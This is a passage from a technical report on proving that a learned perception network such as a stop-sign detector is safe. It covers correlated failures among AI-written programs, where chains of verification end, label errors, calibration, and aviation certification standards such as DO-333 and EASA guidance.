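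Language models now make it easy to produce many versions of a program, and researchers have measured how much different models' failures overlap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They combined 23 models from several vendors with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests.

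On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected under independence. Voting still helped: a single program failed 387 times on average and a group of three 131 times, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed. But if failures had been independent, the average group of three would have failed only about 0.3 times. Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

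Writing the programs in different languages made little difference. Shape of Code counts the joint failures within each language and finds 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. If those counts and the total of 429 come from the same runs, two or more programs in each language failed on at least 416 of the same inputs.

The choice of model matters more. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages with three prompt styles. They then simulated majority votes and compared the improvement with what would have been possible if failures had been independent.

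| Programs that vote | Share of the possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|
| Three | 43% |
| Five | 44% |
| Groups from a single model | Under 30% |

With five programs, the vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. By these figures, it would have risen to about 0.95 if the programs had failed independently. The benefit depended much more on the choice of models than on the language or the prompt. Nogueira and colleagues inspected the programs by hand and found that even different patterns of failure often had the same cause.

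Part of this shortfall comes from the baseline, which treats all tests of a problem as equally hard. Some of the measured dependence may therefore be the effect Eckhardt and Lee described rather than a sign that the models reason alike. The shortfall affects someone who relies on the vote in the same way whatever its cause.

Both studies measured programs, so their percentages don't apply to stop-sign detectors, but the studies do suggest which kinds of separation to distrust. Developers often build vision networks by adapting a publicly available pretrained network. If f and g start from the same pretrained network, they resemble two programs written by the same language model, even if the later training images differ.

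### What would support a claim of independence

The most direct evidence comes from testing f on signs that g misses. If g misses 2% of signs, a team that labels 750 signs will find about 15 misses. If f brakes for all 15, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 20% on its failure rate for such signs, and the bound falls from 200 to 40 failures per million frames. If the team labels 7,500 signs and f brakes for all 150 that g misses, the limit is 2% and the bound is 4 per million.

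Collecting this evidence takes as much work as testing f directly. In the larger test, f brakes for all 7,500 signs, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.04% on its miss rate without using g. This again means at most 4 failures per million frames.

The result also applies to only one version of f, unlike a measurement of g's misses, because a new version may fail on signs the old one handled. A team that relies on f and g making different errors therefore has to test each version on fresh images and loses the main saving the proof offered.

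Using two different specification networks avoids this difficulty. Suppose the prover shows that f brakes whenever g₁ outputs yes, and separately that f brakes whenever g₂ does. Then f can fail only on signs that both g₁ and g₂ miss. If people label 750 signs and at least one of the networks detects each sign, the joint miss rate is at most 0.4%, and the bound is 40 failures per million frames. This holds for every version of f that passes both proofs, however it was trained. The prover handles only two networks per query, but f has to brake for the false alarms of both g₁ and g₂.

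A regulator could publish g₁ and keep g₂ secret. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, compare formal specifications to machine learning data. Specifications developers never see can serve as an independent test, like images held out of training. If a regulator publishes every specification, developers can fix whatever the automatic checks find and leave other faults in place.

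If f is trained until it satisfies g₁ and is then also proved to satisfy the hidden g₂, that is some evidence that f has learned more than the peculiarities of g₁. The evidence is weak if g₁ and g₂ miss mostly the same signs, which the regulator can check on labelled images before it examines f. The regulator also has to limit the number of attempts, because the developers learn something about g₂ from every counterexample it returns.

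## Where does the chain of checks end?

A regulator that verifies f against two specification networks still needs to know how many signs both networks miss. It could compare them with a third network, h, which might be larger and more accurate, but h also misses some signs, and somebody has to find out how many.

### Each learned link adds to the bound

Suppose h misses 1% of stop signs, and g misses another 0.5% that h detects. Whenever g misses a sign, either h misses it too or the two networks disagree about it, so g misses at most 1.5%.

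> share missed by g ≤ share missed by h + share that h detects and g misses

The true figure lies between 0.5%, if g detects every sign that h misses, and 1.5%, if g detects none of them.

A team can estimate the last term from unlabelled driving by counting the frames on which h outputs yes and g outputs no. If signs appear in 1% of frames, 0.5% of signs comes to one frame in 20,000. False alarms by h inflate the count, which makes the estimate conservative. The 1% for h is harder to estimate, because h can't reveal the signs it misses. If the team compares h with a fourth network, that comparison adds its own disagreements. Ten such comparisons at 0.5% each would add 5 percentage points.

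A prover can remove a term from the bound by showing that g outputs yes on every image where h does, since g then misses no more signs than h. But even with a proof at every link, the bound can't fall below the miss rate of the last network in the chain, and that rate has to be established without comparing that network to another one.

Comparing g with h can still reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose h is too large for any prover, but people have tested it on labelled images and found that it misses at most 0.05% of signs. A team can then retrain g as often as it likes and compare each version with h on fresh unlabelled frames. If a version disagrees with h on 0.5% of signs, it misses at most 0.55%. Here the chain ends at the labels used to test h, and the team can use those same labels to check many versions of g.

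### Three ways for a chain of reasons to go

The ancient sceptics, as Sextus Empiricus reports them, argued that a chain of reasons must either continue forever, return to a claim that was itself in doubt, or stop at an assumption that nobody gives a reason for. They concluded that people should suspend judgement.

A team that keeps adding better judges will eventually run out of money, and the last network in the chain will be unchecked. If the team trains h on labels from g and then uses h to check g, the check is circular.

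Some philosophers hold that claims can support one another without any foundation, as matching witness accounts do. Matching accounts are good evidence only if the witnesses didn't confer and each is at least somewhat reliable. Separately trained networks tend to get the same hard images wrong, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

The remaining option is to end the chain with evidence of a different kind, so that a fault in training doesn't also corrupt the check. This evidence doesn't have to be certain, but people should be able to examine it without running another model.

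### Human labels

The chain usually ends at a set of images labelled by people, who also make mistakes. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used software to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and had people check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, with 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST and at least 6% for the validation images of ImageNet. Labels for expert questions can be worse. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of the questions in a widely used exam for language models contained an error, and they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined.

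If a labeller marks a stop sign where there is none and the stop-sign detector g correctly outputs no, the team records a miss that didn't happen, and the bound is too cautious. If a labeller overlooks a real sign, the image is left out of the set of sign images, so a miss by g on that image goes unrecorded.

Suppose 10,000 images contain a sign and the labellers overlook 100 of them, mostly because the signs are small or half hidden. If g misses 60 of those 100 and 40 of the other 9,900, the team records a miss rate of 0.4% when the true rate is 1%. In general, g's true miss rate can exceed the recorded one by up to the share of signs that the labellers overlooked. Labelling more images in the same way doesn't reduce this gap. To show that g misses at most one sign in 10,000, a team needs labellers who overlook far fewer than one in 10,000.

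A second labeller catches some of the omissions, but images that are hard for one person tend to be hard for another. Labels that don't come from looking at the image would be better. A road authority's register of signs, combined with the car's recorded position and direction, can show that a sign stands 40 metres ahead even if snow covers it. A prover can't use the register, but a team can use it to label test images. The register misses temporary signs and signs that nobody recorded, so the authority has to send people to check a sample of roads.

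No such register exists for harmful medical advice. A regulator could define a reply as harmful if two of three doctors on a panel say so. The labels would then be right by definition, apart from clerical errors, but the panel might still be wrong about whether a reply would harm patients.

### Physical outcomes

Nobody has to label a collision, and we can establish whether one occurred without relying on f, g or the labellers' judgement of the image. Outcomes are therefore the most convincing evidence about the true property, but they are also expensive and slow to collect.

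Most missed stop signs cause no accident, because the junction is empty. Suppose one missed sign in 500 leads to a collision. If a fleet passes a million signs without a collision, the rule of three puts the collision rate at no more than 3 per million signs. The cars could still be missing up to 1,500 signs per million, or 0.15%. A collision-free record therefore gives a much looser limit on missed signs than on collisions. When a collision does occur, investigators also have to work out whether a missed sign caused it.

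Outcomes are even harder to use for a medical chatbot, because its users are often ill before they ask. A clinical trial run to the usual standards would need about 163,000 patients in each of two groups to find out whether the chatbot's advice raises the rate of a complication from 1% to 1.1%. Researchers would also have to give one group the advice whose safety is in doubt.

Outcomes are a better place to end the chain of checks when failures do little harm and show up quickly. For example, when a warehouse robot lifts a foam block, people can see within seconds whether its grip is good enough, and a dropped block does little damage.

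### A domain small enough to check completely

If there are few enough possible inputs, people can label all of them, and no labels have to be inferred. A person who labels one picture every two seconds, eight hours a day, can label about 3.6 million in a working year. There are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible pictures of 5 × 5 black or white pixels, so one person would need roughly nine years to label them all. For pictures of 6 × 6 pixels, it would take 19,000 years. Labelling every possible picture therefore becomes impractical at sizes far too small for a person to recognise a stop sign.

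If the developers can practically collect a complete set of answers, they can store it in a table and drop g. For larger domains, they can get a complete set only if a rule supplies the answers, as one does for the largest of four numbers, and they can then put that rule into the specification.

Aviation regulators consider a weaker version of completeness. In a March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suggests, as one method, dividing the operating conditions into boxes and counting the data points in each. With ten ranges of distance, ten of viewing angle, and five each of light, weather and fading, there are 12,500 boxes. One image in each is enough to show that no combination is absent from the data. To limit g's misses to 2% within every box, the team would need about 150 clean images in each, or 1.9 million in total. The boxes also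 cover only the conditions that someone thought to list, and EASA points out that nobody can codify every possible image background.

### A written condition on the whole system

Engineers can sometimes avoid defining a stop sign at all, by writing a condition on the whole car. For example, they can require it to stay at least two metres from every other object while it is moving:

> for every time t and every object i: if speed(t) > 0, then distance(car, i, t) ≥ 2 m

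Speeds and distances are ordinary numbers, so people can read this requirement and argue about it. No part of it depends on how a trained network classifies vehicles or pedestrians.

The engineers then work backwards to find what the perception network must do. A car travelling at 15 metres a second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 18.75 metres to stop. If half a second passes before the brakes act, it covers another 7.5 metres, and the margin adds another 2 metres. The network must therefore report a stationary obstacle by the time it is about 28 metres away. If the obstacle comes into view at 60 metres and the camera takes ten frames a second, the network has 21 frames in which to detect it.

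This gives a more useful target than "never miss an obstacle". Missing an obstacle in one frame, or even five, does no harm. Missing it in all 21 is dangerous, and this can easily happen when the cause persists, as low sun does. A specification network that classifies single frames can't distinguish a brief miss from one that lasts all 21 frames.

However, the proof needs a model that connects the car's position to the images its camera records, and another of how everything else on the road moves. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a world model that covers all of the system's safety-relevant future effects and, where feasible, includes too many possibilities rather than too few. This is hard to do usefully on a road. If the model allows other drivers to do anything, a lorry can always swerve into the car, and no car satisfies the requirement. Someone has to check any assumption that other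 drivers behave sensibly. A trained image generator, which Cai and colleagues use in place of a camera, is another learned component that the proof depends on.

A car can also meet the written condition while breaking the law. If it rolls through a stop sign at an empty junction, it keeps its distance from everything, but a pedestrian who expects cars to stop there may step out. For the chatbot, the equivalent would be a measurable condition on the patient's health, but the developers can't observe the patient's health in time or model it well. Conditions on the whole system work best when the harm is physical contact or a quantity leaving its safe range.

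### A record of operation

A long record of use tests f, the camera, the rounding in the processor and the traffic together. Engineers relied on such records before they had much theory. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while a better understanding of engineering later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. They use the example to argue for theory, but it also shows that people know the theory is good by counting the bridges that collapsed.

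The record has to be very long when failures are rare. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than American drivers do. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

The record then describes only the version of f that produced it. A carmaker that releases a new version every month can't wait twelve years for each, and has to argue that the old record still applies. A record for g would stay useful longer, since g can stay the same across versions of f. Cars could run g in the background and compare its output with the register of signs, but a car that passes the same 50 signs on every commute soon adds very little new evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect the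 use of powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and recommend assuming that conditions will shift.

### What calibration can do

The chain of checks ends at cases with known answers, but the proof is meant to help with cases whose answers nobody knows. Historians and philosophers of science have argued about the step from the known cases to the unknown ones. In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins describes what happened after the physicist Joseph Weber claimed, around 1970, to have detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other laboratories built detectors and found nothing. Physicists couldn't tell whose detectors worked without knowing whether there were waves to detect, and they couldn't know that without a working detector. Collins calls this the experimenter's regress and argues that reasoning from the data alone could not end it.

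The philosopher and physicist Allan Franklin replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that physicists calibrate their instruments. Weber's critics put pulses of known energy into their bars and confirmed that their detectors registered the pulses. Weber accepted that the critics' analysis was better than his at finding these pulses, but answered that real waves might have a different shape. The critics then analysed their data in Weber's way too, and still found no waves. Franklin concludes that the physicists settled the dispute with several good reasons, including calibration.

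Testing g, the stop-sign detector, on staged signs is like calibrating an instrument with artificial pulses. Collins objects that calibration assumes the artificial signal resembles the unknown one, and this objection applies fully to g. If g detects 3,000 known signs, a team has excellent grounds to reject the suspicion that g never outputs yes, and a sound estimate of how often it misses similar signs, but has learned almost nothing about how g handles a frost pattern that none of those signs had.

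People trust other instruments between their calibration points because they know how those instruments work. A mercury thermometer calibrated at 0 and 100 degrees is also reliable at 50, since mercury expands almost evenly in that range. People also know that the thermometer stops working at about −39 degrees, where mercury freezes. Nobody has a comparable account of what g does between two photographs.

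Learning theory tries to supply a general one. EASA's concept paper asks applicants for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit the gap G between a network's error rate on its n training examples and its error rate in operation. One classic bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ, is

> G < √( (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

where d, the network's VC dimension, measures how many different patterns networks of that design can fit. The smallest traffic-sign detector of Xie and colleagues has 1,357 parameters. If its VC dimension is also 1,357, keeping the gap below one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 170 million training images. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of data, and allows bounds from a separate test set instead. By the rule of three, 300 test images without an error are enough for a limit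 of 1%. Both methods assume that new images come from the same source as the known ones, so neither answers Collins.

A proof can help a little here. If a person has labelled one image as a stop sign, a robustness proof for g extends that label to a tiny region around the image, much as the physics of mercury extends a thermometer's calibration point. EASA wrote in 2024 that formal methods appeared to be limited to such local evaluations.

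### How aviation decides when a proof may replace a test

Aviation authorities have long had to decide when a tool's output is good enough to replace human work. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, assigns software a level based on how bad a failure would be, with A for catastrophic failures and C for major ones. A tool must be qualified, following DO-330, if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. The requirements are strictest for tools that can introduce an error into the aircraft's software, such as code generators. They are lighter for a tool that can only miss an error, but become stricter if its result is also used to justify skipping other checks.

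DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, lets applicants replace some tests with formal analysis under certain conditions. This report adds the right-hand column, which applies those conditions to the stop-sign requirement.

| Condition | Does a proof against g meet it? |
|---|---|
| The notation has a precise mathematical meaning | Yes, because both networks are sets of equations |
| The method never reports a property as true when it may be false | Only if the prover is sound for the arithmetic in the car, or a checker confirms the proof |
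| The applicant states and justifies every assumption | Partly: the input set is easy to state, but data must show that the camera's images belong to it |
| The formal requirement correctly expresses the written one | Not by inspection; people can only measure how often g is wrong |
| Tests on the real hardware confirm what the analysis cannot cover | Yes, if the developer runs them |

The fourth condition is the obstacle, because no reviewer can sign off on g by reading it.

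A developer might try to qualify g as a tool, which would require writing down what g must do and showing that g does it. If the requirement is "output yes whenever a stop sign is in view", one known miss shows that g fails it. If the requirement is "miss at most 0.1% of signs under these conditions", labelled images can support the claim that g meets it, but that claim is statistical, and any proof that relies on g then depends on it.

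A paper by EASA (2026) for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities applies the older principle to AI-based tools. A tool may not need qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified", but if people rely on its output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. A specification network needs qualification under this principle because the proof covers images that nobody has seen, so nobody can have verified what g outputs on them.

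The rules for machine learning are unfinished. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not yet answered them in September. A second proposal is to apply the general rules to particular fields of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft of its next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation.

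The industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a separate standard, ED-324, also called ARP6983. Existing standards expect source code that people can trace back to functional requirements. A design that a machine learns is not directly traceable in this way, and the new standard should fill that gap, according to the two bodies' presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service, and only up to level C. It was planned for June 2026, but the page of EUROCAE's AI working group, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting information to follow in mid-2027. Outside aviation, a draft ISO standard on functional safety and AI has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to workshop slides by ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux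 in safety-critical systems.

In the presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE write that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That fairly describes how g could be accepted. Someone sets a limit on its misses in advance, independent data show that g stays within it, and an authority accepts the remaining risk. Under the conditions in DO-333, though, g is unlikely to be accepted as a definition that lets a developer skip tests on real stop signs. A developer could more plausibly get credit for the narrower claim that f brakes whenever g outputs yes, and then support g with the kind of evidence EASA expects for a network used in flight, namely verified labels and test images that share no data point with the training set. If developers change the network or its data after a disappointing test, they may also need new test images.

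The sceptics would object that an authority's signature ends the chain of checks only by agreement. That is true, and other work on assurance makes this explicit. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, defines assurance as grounds for "sufficient confidence". It counts a system as assured once the relevant people have that confidence and have accepted the case for it. Their agreement deserves respect to the extent that they could see the evidence and could have refused.

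### What to disclose with the proof

Outsiders can't judge a proof against g if its developer publishes only the claim that the proof succeeded. Most of the following takes little extra effort to publish once the work is done.

1. **What the proof covers.** The claim should name the exact files, for example: "On every image in set S, version 12 of f outputs 'decelerate' whenever version 3 of g outputs yes."

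2. **The misses of g.** The developer should give counts as well as percentages, broken down by condition, as in "none missed of 3,000 signs, including 60 with snow". The reader also needs to know where and when the images come from, and whether anyone used them to train or repair either network.

3. **How often g outputs yes.** A rate for ordinary frames and another for frames with signs are enough to rule out a vacuous proof and to show how often the car will brake for nothing.

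4. **The input set.** A definition in symbols is hard to judge, so the developer should also record some ordinary driving and report what share of the frames belongs to the set. If the set consists of small regions around training images, the share may well be zero, since two photographs taken a moment apart usually differ by more than the permitted amount.

5. **The source of the labels.** This includes the instructions to the labellers, how many people saw each image, how often they disagreed, and whether a network proposed the labels. An estimate of how many signs they overlooked sets the lowest miss rate that anyone can claim for g.

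6. **A proof that others can re-check.** The developer should publish the proof with the name of the checker that accepted it, and state whether it concerns exact numbers or the arithmetic in the car. Steps that the checker didn't cover, such as the rescaling of images, belong here too.

7. **What would void the claim.** Kapusta and colleagues hold that a declaration of assurance must depend on activities that maintain it, with new checks at intervals or after certain events. Retraining either network voids the proof at once. A new camera, or sale in a country whose stop signs look different, voids the measurement of g. The developer can also commit to a numerical trigger. If g really misses at most 0.1% of signs, a yearly check on 1,000 fresh signs should turn up about one miss, and four or more would occur at most about 2% of the time. A developer could undertake in advance to withdraw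 the claim if that happens.
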